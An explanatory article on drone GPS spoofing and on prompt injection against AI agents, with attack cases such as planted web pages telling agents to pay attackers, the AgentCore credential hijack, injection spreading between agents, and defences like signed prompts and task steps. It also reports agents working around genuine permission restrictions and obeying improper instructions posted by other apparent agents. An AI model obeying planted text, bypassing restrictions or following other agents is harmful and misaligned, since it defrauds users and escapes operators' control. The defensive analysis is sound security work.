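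The test also favoured the attackers. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) described the target as an unprotected drone in ideal conditions, and its mode for flying without GPS was off. Humphreys agreed at the hearing that the result applied to civilian signals, so it did not make Iran's claim about a military aircraft much more likely to be true.

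Khan and colleagues list DJI, Parrot and 3DR models among the other civilian drones that researchers have since reported spoofing. In 2012, Humphreys was not very worried about the drone he had spoofed, because it weighed only 13 pounds (6 kilograms), but he feared that larger drones would enter shared airspace with the same weakness. He recommended that the government require spoofing-resistant navigation on non-recreational drones above 18 pounds (8 kilograms).

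### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

The drones that went astray in 2026 were much larger and carried explosives. Ukraine sends long-range drones north to attack refineries and ports in Russia, and some have ended up in Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. In March, drones hit all three countries, and one struck the chimney of a power station.

On 7 May two drones crossed from Russian airspace into Latvia and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reported that the strike damaged four empty oil tanks and injured no one. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned three days later. The same day Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia.

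On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. It was the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). The next day another drone alert sent people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, into shelters and closed the city's airport.

Lithuania published its own evidence a week later. It counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025, and estimated their reach at 450 kilometres. Livingstone, who took these figures from Reuters, reported that Lithuania had concluded Russia was using the transmitters to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace.

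Some of this is well established. Ukraine accepts that the drones in Latvia were its own, and nobody disputes the damage. Aircraft also record the interference, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on government statements. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) describes a map of aircraft data from 3 November that shows interference along almost all of NATO's eastern edge, including heavy interference near Kaliningrad and in Lithuania.

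It is less certain that spoofing caused each diversion, because jammed or faulty drones can also drift off course. The figure of 450 kilometres also needs care, because satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks a ground transmitter's signal from reaching distant, low-flying aircraft. An airliner at 11,000 metres could receive a signal from 450 kilometres away, but a drone at 300 metres would lose it beyond roughly 100 kilometres. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so if Russia spoofed the drones that hit the depot, it probably did so from somewhere closer, such as the Russian mainland, which the drones had just crossed.

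The least certain claim is that Russia chose where the drones went. It comes from Ukraine, which would otherwise be blamed for bombing a friendly country, and from Lithuania, which was asking NATO for stronger air defences. Russia has an obvious reason to broadcast false signals around its ports and refineries even if it doesn't care where the drones end up. Steering them to a particular place would require the close tracking that Humphreys described. Two strays hit an oil depot, which is suggestive because Ukraine had been sending drones against oil facilities in Russia, but this could be a coincidence. Comparing a recovered drone's flight log with its radar track would provide much better evidence.

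The incursions continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 to 11 November, while Ukraine was attacking north-west Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and authorities told residents in parts of all three countries to take shelter. No injuries were reported there.

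*GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2 December 2026) reported that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the interference, while an analyst traced the wave over Stockholm to a ship that had switched off its tracking device. Both could be right if the ship was working for Russia. But the differing accounts show that the source of interference can be hard to identify even when many aircraft detect it.

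### Authenticating satellite signals

Satellites cannot sign their signals the way MAVLink signs commands, because they would have to share the secret key with every receiver. Anyone who extracted it from a single receiver could forge signals for all the others. Armed forces can share a key because they control who has their receivers. Humphreys did not think civilians could do the same, because military receivers were bulkier and more expensive and loading the keys would be troublesome.

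Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, gets around the problem with a delay. Its authentication service, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), works in four steps:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data, such as its orbit and clock corrections, and a code computed from those data with a key that is still secret.
2. The receiver stores the data and the code.
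3. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver recomputes the code with the key and rejects the data if the results differ.

Receivers accept only codes that arrived before the key was released, so a forger who learns the key on its release cannot use it to make codes they will accept. The receiver also has to check that the key is real. It can easily calculate earlier keys in the chain from a later one, but the reverse is impractical. Galileo signs the start of the chain with a public-key signature, which any receiver can check without holding a secret.

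The receiver needs a roughly correct clock to determine whether a code arrived before its key, and it must not take the time from the signals it is checking.

The European Union declared OSNMA operational in July 2025. Khan and colleagues note that existing receivers need new firmware before it can protect them. A drone that still accepts unauthenticated GPS signals alongside Galileo's may also remain vulnerable.

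The larger limitation is that OSNMA authenticates the signal's data but not its arrival time, which the receiver also uses to calculate its position. If an attacker rebroadcasts a genuine signal with a delay, the orbit data and authentication code are still correct. But a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance, and a clock check that works in seconds cannot detect it. OSNMA can therefore prove that the data came from Galileo, but not that the signal came directly from the satellite.

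Chimera, a scheme that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for GPS, addresses part of this gap. It authenticates the data and also puts hidden marks in the ranging code, the pattern that receivers use to measure arrival times. An attacker cannot predict the marks, so a signal he generates will lack them. The receiver stores the signal and looks for the marks once it has the key. But an attacker who relays the entire genuine signal also relays the marks, so Chimera makes this attack harder but not impossible. The scheme was still experimental in August 2025, when the United States launched a test satellite, NTS-3, that carried it.

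Delays in verifying GPS signals are a problem for a moving aircraft. In 2012, Humphreys reviewed early proposals for signing GPS signals, under which a receiver working alone might wait up to five minutes for a key. Aviation required a warning within two seconds of a fault. The operator could send keys to the drone faster over its control link, but an attacker who compromised that link could then also weaken the drone's protection against false GPS signals.

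Humphreys warned the House that even a good scheme for authenticating GPS signals would be much weaker than the signatures that protect messages on the internet. A signed message is valid whenever it arrives, provided nobody has altered it. A navigation receiver also has to check whether the signal arrived on time, and the result of that check is only probably right.

Receivers can also compare GPS with other satellite systems, such as Galileo and Russia's GLONASS, so that an attacker has to fake them all consistently. Humphreys thought this was worthwhile and that drone makers could do it immediately, but he estimated that spoofing would get harder only in proportion to the number of signals.

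### Navigating without satellites

A drone that can navigate without satellites is harder to divert. It can start with its motion sensors, which measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation without receiving any signals an attacker could fake. The autopilot adds up the accelerations to get the drone's speed, then adds up the speeds to get its position.

Small errors grow quickly in this process. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the error in position after time t is:

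error = ½ × b × t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the position is wrong by half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Errors in measuring rotation increase the position error, because the autopilot then adds the acceleration in the wrong direction. Better sensors slow the growth of the error, but they cost more and are often heavier.

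Autopilots use satellite positions to correct errors in their motion sensors, so the two sources are not fully independent. A false position can therefore distort the motion-sensor data that should have exposed it. Humphreys warned that a slow enough deception could go unnoticed even on a crewed airliner, because its navigation system also uses GPS to estimate these errors.

A drone can also measure its movement with cameras. Software follows features on the ground from one image to the next and works out how far the drone has travelled. The estimate drifts more slowly than one from motion sensors alone, but errors still accumulate because each step starts from the last estimate. To remove them, the drone has to recognise where it is, for example by matching the camera's view with stored satellite photographs. Darkness, fog and fresh snow can prevent a match, as can open water, where there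 is little to recognise.

In terrain matching, the drone measures the rise and fall of the land beneath it and looks for the same profile on a stored elevation map. Cruise missiles navigated this way before GPS was complete. The method works in the dark but needs distinctive terrain, so it is of little use over the sea or a flat plain. An ambiguous profile can also match the wrong place, and the drone may then make a large correction in the wrong direction.

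Zeng and colleagues conclude that motion sensors and cameras can support navigation only for short periods, and that satellites are the only practical source of precise positions over longer ones. This is reasonable for a small commercial drone, which has little room for extra equipment. A military drone on a long flight can tolerate larger errors if it gets an occasional fix from the ground below, and its makers have more reason to pay for the equipment.

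### The likeness to an AI agent misled by a document

An agent that reads a planted document is in a similar position to a spoofed drone. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant from the earlier example to invite every applicant who holds a nursing licence, and an applicant without one claims in his CV to have it. The recruiter's request is genuine, and the assistant has to read the CV to carry it out. It follows the request faithfully and invites the wrong person. Checking the recruiter's password would not have prevented this, just as signing the operator's commands would not have prevented the dive at White Sands.

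False text planted in a document that an agent reads is more like a false satellite signal than a forged command. A forged command reaches the drone over a link that only the operator should be using, so the drone can reject anything without her signature. Satellite signals and documents are meant to come from outside, and a machine that refused them all would be useless for most of its work. The attacker also does not need the operator's key or the user's account, because he only has to put false information where the machine will look for it.

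Spoofing a drone's satellite signals is most like deceiving an AI agent when the agent only treats false content as true. The comparison fails when the content contains an instruction, as in indirect prompt injection. Counterfeit satellite signals can change a drone's computed position and time, but they cannot give it a new mission. The spoofed Hornet Mini, for example, was still trying to hover while it dived. But if a CV tells a recruiter's AI assistant to forward every other applicant's details to a stranger, and the model complies, the assistant is doing the attacker's task instead of the recruiter's.

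Checking the content is also harder for an agent than for a drone. A drone has one true position, and its motion sensors, barometer and camera each provide some evidence of it. The recruiting assistant could look up a nursing licence in an official register, but many claims it reads, such as an applicant's reasons for leaving a job, have no second source.

Authentication would also help an agent less than it helps a drone. A few organisations operate all the navigation satellites, and none of them means to mislead its users, so a drone has good reason to trust a signal proven to be theirs. But an agent reads material from countless authors, some of whom do mean to mislead it. If a job applicant lies in a CV, a signature would prove only that the applicant wrote it.

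Someone spoofing a drone has to transmit within range of it and keep transmitting for as long as the deception is meant to last. An attacker who plants a document for AI agents to read has nothing more to do, and the document can mislead every agent that opens it, including ones the attacker has never heard of.

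## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent can mistake text it was asked to process for an instruction, because a language model reads both in one sequence and developers can only train it to tell them apart. Researchers have used this weakness to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot and to take over whole groups of agents on Amazon's cloud. By mid-2026 criminals were planting instructions on websites for agents to find. Training has made the newest models much harder to hijack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, but attacks in an outside benchmark hijacked it in 7.6% of cases. British and American government guidance advises containing the flaw, because no known defence removes it.

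### Why a model can obey text it should only process

Before a language model reads anything, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents become one long row of tokens. From this row the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

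The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the row and runs the calculation again. A 200-token answer takes 200 rounds, and so does a 200-token tool call, because a tool call is also text that the model writes.

Every token in a model's input can influence its output, and nothing in the calculation limits the influence of tokens from an untrusted web page. Developers put markers around each piece of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and their software can keep genuine markers out of a document's text. But the markers are tokens too, and how much they affect the output depends on the model's training.

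Training also makes the model likely to follow instructions. A model that has only learned to predict text from the internet may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good responses and by rewarding it for completing tasks. It learns that a request in its context window is usually followed by text that carries it out. In most of these examples, the person making the request was entitled to make it, so obeying was correct.

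Suppose a librarian asks an agent to summarise twenty readers' reviews of a novel for a newsletter. One reader, as a joke, has ended his review by asking anyone who summarises it to write in rhyme. The agent would most likely have written its summary in prose, but once this request enters its context window, a poem becomes more likely. How much more likely depends on the reader's wording, the surrounding text and the model's training. If the agent writes a poem, the librarian gets something she didn't ask for, even though nobody has broken into the library's system and all its software has worked as designed.

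The agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds in a document, so it could not solve this by ignoring them all. If the librarian asks it to prepare the newsletter according to the printer's guidelines, it has to do what the guidelines say. A request for short paragraphs is an instruction to follow in those guidelines, but only a reader's opinion in a review. The agent has to infer this difference from what it thinks the librarian meant, and an attacker can try to distort that inference through the same text the agent is judging.

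### The first descriptions, in 2022 and 2023

Several people found the flaw independently in 2022. The security company Preamble says it reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May. In September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that text from a user could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3, and the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection. These were direct attacks, and because most applications could then only return text, the usual result was an embarrassing answer.

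Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). An application that retrieves web pages or emails lets strangers insert instructions into the model's context window. They demonstrated the problem on Microsoft's Bing Chat and warned that a hijacked application could steal data or spread the planted instructions to other systems. Researchers have since demonstrated both attacks on agents with far more access than Bing Chat had.

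### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw that let one crafted email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, explains that Copilot processed hidden text in the email during its background work. The security company Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before the details became public in June 2025. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

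*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns from 2026 in which attackers planted web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents. The security company Zscaler found both in use. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a programming library. Text invisible to human visitors instructed agents working on code to buy a $3 licence key, with the money going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text instructed agents to treat the fake site as authoritative. The attackers had also pushed both sites up the search rankings, which made agents more likely to find them.

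It is less clear how often these attacks worked. Mascellino reports no payments by agents outside Zscaler's own tests. In those tests, Zscaler ran its agent against the sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but neither did so when Zscaler gave them the genuine site for comparison. Their mistake was closer to a false observation than to a forged command, and a second source corrected it, as a second sensor can correct a drone's false reading.

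No single update can stop this kind of attack, because it doesn't depend on a fault in one product. Search engines can remove the pages and developers can train models to resist them, but the attacker can put up another page with little effort.

The AgentCore demonstration shows how much an agent's permissions can add to the damage from a hijack. AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running companies' AI agents. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Decoder, researchers at Zenity Labs hijacked one publicly accessible agent with a single prompt injection and got it to disclose its temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud. With those credentials, they could compromise every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. They could read private conversations, download the agents' code, steal stored passwords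 and keys, and alter an agent's long-term memory so that the hijack would persist beyond the original conversation.

The prompt injection gave the researchers control of only one agent. They reached the others because AgentCore's default permissions let each agent read, change and delete all the others in its account and region. An agent that answers customers' questions does not need this access. Like PX4's default of leaving message signing off, these permissions are dangerous if nobody changes them before the system goes into use. ClawBeat reports no criminal attack of this kind and no fix from Amazon. It advises customers to restrict their agents' permissions themselves.

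Other flaws lie in the software around the model. Cross describes two in Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026. The framework connected the model's output to tools in a way that could let a prompt injection run unauthorised code. Either a model that resisted the injection or a safer framework would have prevented this.

An attacker may not need to confuse the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude's extension started any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, without checking that the click came from the user. The click was an unauthenticated command, much like an unsigned message to a drone. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical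 if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

A hijack can also spread between agents, at least in a laboratory. Cross cites an October report by the security company Adversa AI on work that OpenAI's testers did with simulated tools. Some planted instructions led GPT agents to pursue the attacker's goal and to copy the instructions into the emails, files and Slack messages they wrote. Another agent that read one of these could then be hijacked, even if it never read anything from outside the company.

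### How OpenAI tests its models

OpenAI measures resistance to prompt injection with GPT-Red, a language model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red practised against defending models, and both sides improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one trial, GPT-Red manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

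OpenAI's *Unlocking self-improvement GPT-Red* reports that the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, and that it also trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red to make the model more robust. A model's score in this test therefore partly reflects practice against the same kind of attacker, so it is good evidence of resistance to GPT-Red but weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who use different methods.

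In these tests, an attempt is one attack by GPT-Red on a model in a test environment. GPT-Red plays the user in the direct tests and plants instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a tool's response in the indirect tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the percentages measure successful attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use.

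In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted about 99.95% of direct attacks and 96.23% of indirect ones. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 99.99% and 99.79% for Astra, a more capable model. Astra failed against indirect attacks about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most ChatGPT users did not get Astra. In October OpenAI gave paying users GPT-6 Sol and free users the smaller GPT-6 Luna. It covered their safety in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on that document, gives Sol's resistance as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect attacks. Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, whose system card appeared on 17 November.

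Luna's result is odd because the previous Luna resisted 97.06% of indirect attacks in August. The new model may be easier to hijack, or OpenAI may have made the test harder. The company warns that its tests change over time and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

An agent trained to resist prompt injections can also mistake a genuine restriction for an attack. 鲍 reports that OpenAI's models sometimes did this in tests of whether they respect warnings, such as a notice that they lack permission to open a file. An agent that makes this mistake may then work around the restriction.

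### Results from outside attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, held a public contest that invited people to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model at least once. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the contest.

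Gray Swan later tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. The attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. OpenAI highlights the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful actions tested, rather than the success rate per attempt. This chance was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contests took place months before Astra's release, so an attacker who could practise on Astra itself might do better.

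The FrontierBreach benchmark of November 2026 produced higher rates. Its maker, PromptArmor, sells AI security services and so benefits if companies worry about prompt injection. *FrontierBreach* takes professional tasks from GDPval, a collection OpenAI published in 2025, and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor's researchers had discovered. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio while exposed to planted text designed to make it leak data or install ransomware.

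The table compares these results with OpenAI's. All figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. A dash means the sources discussed here give no figure.

| Model | OpenAI, direct | OpenAI, indirect | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | – | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | – | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | – | 10.0% |
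| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | – | – | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about nine times worse on FrontierBreach than in OpenAI's indirect test, and Astra did about 36 times worse. Both companies may have counted correctly, because the test conditions differed. OpenAI had trained both models against GPT-Red, while PromptArmor looked for attacks that work on leading models and advertises its high success rates as an advantage over other benchmarks. The tasks also differed, and PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort. PromptArmor's percentages probably overstate the danger from an ordinary planted web page, and OpenAI's probably understate the danger from a skilled attacker with new methods.

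FrontierBreach is also fairly small. Its percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which suggests that PromptArmor ran 42 tasks five times each and counted each run as an attempt. The margin of error is ±3.8 percentage points for Astra and ±4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, so the benchmark cannot show which of the two is harder to hijack. If repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, the uncertainty is even larger. But the gap between Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model whose weights anyone can download, is far too wide to be chance.

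### Tests on an always-on agent

OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra and read new emails without supervision. In one experiment it gave an agent 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks by GPT-Red, and repeated this 100 times. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another, GPT-Red kept revising a single email in response to the agent's actions, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

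By a common rule of thumb, if none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. For 2,638 attempts, that limit is about 0.11%. But GPT-Red made the attempts in 100 chains, and attempts in the same chain resemble each other. If each chain counts as one trial, the limit rises to 3% per chain. The result is encouraging for the typical target of a persistent attacker, but 100 chains cannot rule out a weakness that a few attackers in a hundred would find.

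Human testers found weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the rules for when a dot must ask its user to confirm an action. The changes worked in the scenarios it retested. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but says that exploiting them usually takes considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. GPT-Red finds more attacks than people do overall, but evidently people can still find some that it misses.

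The source of a planted instruction also affects whether an agent follows it. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents on a browsing task could come across a message board where other apparent agents had posted instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. When they found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 11%, while Astra never did. GPT-6 Sol's rate was nearly four times its rate in the indirect tests with GPT-Red, although nobody had refined these messages to defeat it.

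### What 97.13% means over many attempts

A resistance of 97.13% sounds high, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt failed 97.13% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

P = 1 − 0.9713ⁿ

An attacker who made 24 attempts would have roughly a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance of every attempt failing is 0.9713²⁴, or about 0.497. With 100 attempts, the chance of success would be about 95%. Against Astra, where each attempt has a 99.79% chance of failing, the attacker would need about 330 attempts to reach 50%.

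The calculation probably exaggerates what an attacker gains by repeating an attack. The 97.13% figure is an average over attacks that may differ greatly in strength. In the extreme case, 2.87% of them would work every time and the rest never would, so resending a failed attack would be useless. The US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) found a milder version of this effect in January 2025. When it tried each attack on an agent 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%.

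But an attacker can learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. He may keep changing the text until something works, or practise on his own copy of the agent before attacking the real one. The same institute wrote new attacks for the agent it was testing and raised the success rate from 11%, for the best existing attack, to 81%.

Gray Swan's results show how poorly a rate from one test predicts the outcome of another. If each attempt were independent, OpenAI's rates for indirect attacks would give an attacker about a 44% chance of hijacking GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, and a 3% chance with Astra. Gray Swan's estimates were 27.0% and 8.5%. The calculation overestimated the risk for Sol, the older model, and underestimated it for Astra, probably because Gray Swan used different attacks.

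The outcomes of attempts on different agents are also correlated. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so text that hijacks one has a good chance of hijacking others. If 24 such agents read the same planted page, it might hijack most of them or none. The average number of hijacks could be the same as with independent attempts, but a hijack of most of the agents at once would be much more likely.

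An attacker without the key has a tiny, fixed chance of guessing the MAVLink signature on a drone command, however clever he is. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-6 Sol about once in 35 attempts, but that rate applies only to GPT-Red. A better attacker would succeed more often, and nobody can calculate in advance how much more often.

### Whether developers can remove the flaw

In an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that outsiders trick into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks language models are confusable by nature. He therefore advises designers to make hijacks less likely and limit the harm they can do. If the remaining risk is too great for a system, he suggests that a language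 model may be the wrong tool for it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took a similar position in March 2025. Its guide to attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), concludes that existing defences do not fully protect against prompt injection. It suggests that designers assume an attack is possible whenever a model reads material from an untrusted source.

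The guidance in both documents rests on how language models work, which has not changed even though models have improved a great deal since. A program that keeps database commands separate from data is protected against every possible entry in a form, including ones nobody has thought of, but training a model against known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against new ones. Still, OpenAI reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 3.77% to 0.21% in one generation, and a few more such improvements might make hijacks too rare to matter for many uses.

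Even at a rate of 0.21%, successful attacks may not be rare. If an agent read ten emails a day containing attacks as good as GPT-Red's, it would be hijacked about once every seven weeks on average, whether or not the attempts were independent. That would mean an occasional newsletter in rhyme for the librarian, but it could mean nearly eight fraudulent payments a year for a company whose agent can pay invoices.

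## Proving who gave an AI agent an instruction

A drone with message signing turned on can discard almost any command that lacks a valid signature. An AI agent often has to read emails and web pages from strangers, so it cannot ignore everything unsigned. Signing can still protect an agent if software outside the model checks each action against an order that a person has signed. In one test of this approach, planted text still swayed the models, but the software refused every unauthorised tool call. This approach makes the agent less flexible, because someone has to set out the permitted steps in advance. Developers can instead train models to rank instructions by source, which suits open-ended work better but offers no guarantee of security.

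### Signed labels in the prompt

A prompt is the text that an application assembles and sends to a model. In Peh's *Prompt Fencing* (2025), the application divides the prompt into segments and wraps each one in a "fence", a pair of tags with a signed label. The label gives the segment's type (instructions, content or data) and rates it as trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It can also record the source and the time. The application computes the signature from the segment and its label:

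signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(segment + label))

A gateway, a program between the application and the model, checks every fence with the matching public key and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is wrong. The model then reads the prompt and is supposed to follow only the trusted instructions.

The application, not the text's author, signs each segment. In Peh's example, an application that rates restaurants from customers' reviews signs each review as untrusted content. The signature authenticates that label but proves nothing about the reviewer. The design therefore depends on the application labelling each segment correctly, the key staying secret and the gateway working. If the application labels a poisoned document as trusted, the gateway will let it through.

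Peh tested the idea on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 300 reviews that contained an instruction to award an impossibly high score. Without fences, the instruction worked 119 out of 150 times on Gemini and 141 out of 150 on Claude, but it never worked with fences.

This result shows little about signatures. No current model has learned to interpret fences, so Peh added a warning to the fenced prompts never to obey untrusted segments. The unfenced prompts had no such warning. The models did not check the signatures, so unsigned tags with the same warning would probably have worked as well. Peh describes the experiment as a proof of concept and recommends testing more kinds of attack.

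The signatures did matter in a separate, single-case test. A review contained a fake closing tag followed by a fake trusted fence, and the gateway rejected the prompt before the model could read it. An application that assembles the whole prompt itself could stop this trick more simply by converting any tags in a review into plain text. Signing is more useful when segments pass through several systems on their way to the gateway, since any of those systems could change a label. Creating and checking the fences took about 2 milliseconds per request, compared with about five seconds for the model's response.

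### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent turns one request into many smaller instructions for its tools and for other agents. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing each instruction so that software can trace it back to the user's original request.

Each signed instruction contains its own text, a reference to the "parent" instruction it came from, the user's original request and a policy. The policy lists the resources the agent may use, those it may not use, and constraints such as read-only access. When an agent derives a new instruction, software works out the new policy from those of the parent, the tool and the organisation:

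allowed = allowed by parent ∩ allowed by tool ∩ allowed by organisation

denied = denied by parent ∪ denied by tool ∪ denied by organisation

The symbol ∩ keeps only items on all three lists, and ∪ keeps any item on at least one. If the constraints differ, the strictest applies. The allowed list can therefore never grow from parent to child, and a resource that one instruction denies stays denied in everything derived from that instruction.

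Suppose a recruiter lets her AI assistant read job applications but not the salary database. The assistant asks a second agent to compare the candidates, and the second agent asks a third to look up missing details. The third agent cannot open the salary database, even if instructions hidden in a CV have changed what the other two agents write. A checkpoint in front of each tool verifies the request's signature and checks the request against the policy, and refuses it if either check fails.

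The design also protects the agent's memory with a chain of hashes. After each tool call, software computes a new hash from the previous one, the signed request and the result:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + request signature + result)

Anyone who later inserts a false entry breaks the chain. But the chain shows only what the agent read, not whether it was true, so if a CV contains a lie when the agent first reads it, the lie enters the chain as a genuine result.

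Rajagopalan and Rao assume that an attacker can control the documents and databases an agent reads, but cannot break the cryptography, corrupt the registry of agents or compromise the model's provider. They report detecting every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and an overhead of 1.8%. This is weak evidence, because they do not give the number of attacks and they leave the full details of the evaluation for later. In one category, the attacker rewords a forbidden request to avoid detection. To catch this, the defence uses a language model or similar tool to score how far an instruction has drifted from the user's request, but an attacker may be able to fool that tool too.

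In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples, a document tells an agent to search for a file of login credentials. The signature does not stop this, because agents sign the instructions they derive, including any prompted by a document. The search fails because the policy denies access to credentials. If the denied list had omitted credentials and the allowed list had been broad, the search could have gone ahead with a valid signature. They accept that the need to write complete policies is the biggest limitation of their approach.

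### Signing the steps of a task

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), a system in which a member of staff signs a list of steps before the agent starts work, and the agent cannot sign anything. Each step that uses a tool has a template that names the tool, fixes some of its inputs and may let the agent fill in others within limits.

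Software links the steps together, starting from the last:

last block = last template + a row of zeros

each earlier block = its template + SHA-256(next block)

head = SHA-256(first block) + number of blocks + signature

Each block contains a hash of the next one, so a single signature on the head fixes the content, order and number of all the steps. An attacker who changed step five would also have to change the hash in step four, which would change the hash in step three, and so on back to the head, which the attacker could not re-sign without the private key.

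When the agent runs, a controller outside the model checks the head's signature and then takes the steps one at a time. For each step, it checks the hash, releases the template and waits for the model to propose a tool call. The controller allows the call only if it fits the template. Emails, documents and any unsigned additions to the request can influence what the model proposes, but they cannot add or change a template.

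This makes the agent's task much like a drone's stored mission. It also requires somebody to know the steps beforehand. Weng and colleagues therefore exclude research and coding assistants, which choose their steps as they go. That rules out much of what people use agents for.

NCS assumes that staff keep their signing keys safe and that the hardware handling the keys is sound. It does not assume that the model will resist an attack. Weng and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads while it works:

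| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without NCS | With NCS | Tasks completed when not attacked, without NCS | With NCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% | 0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |

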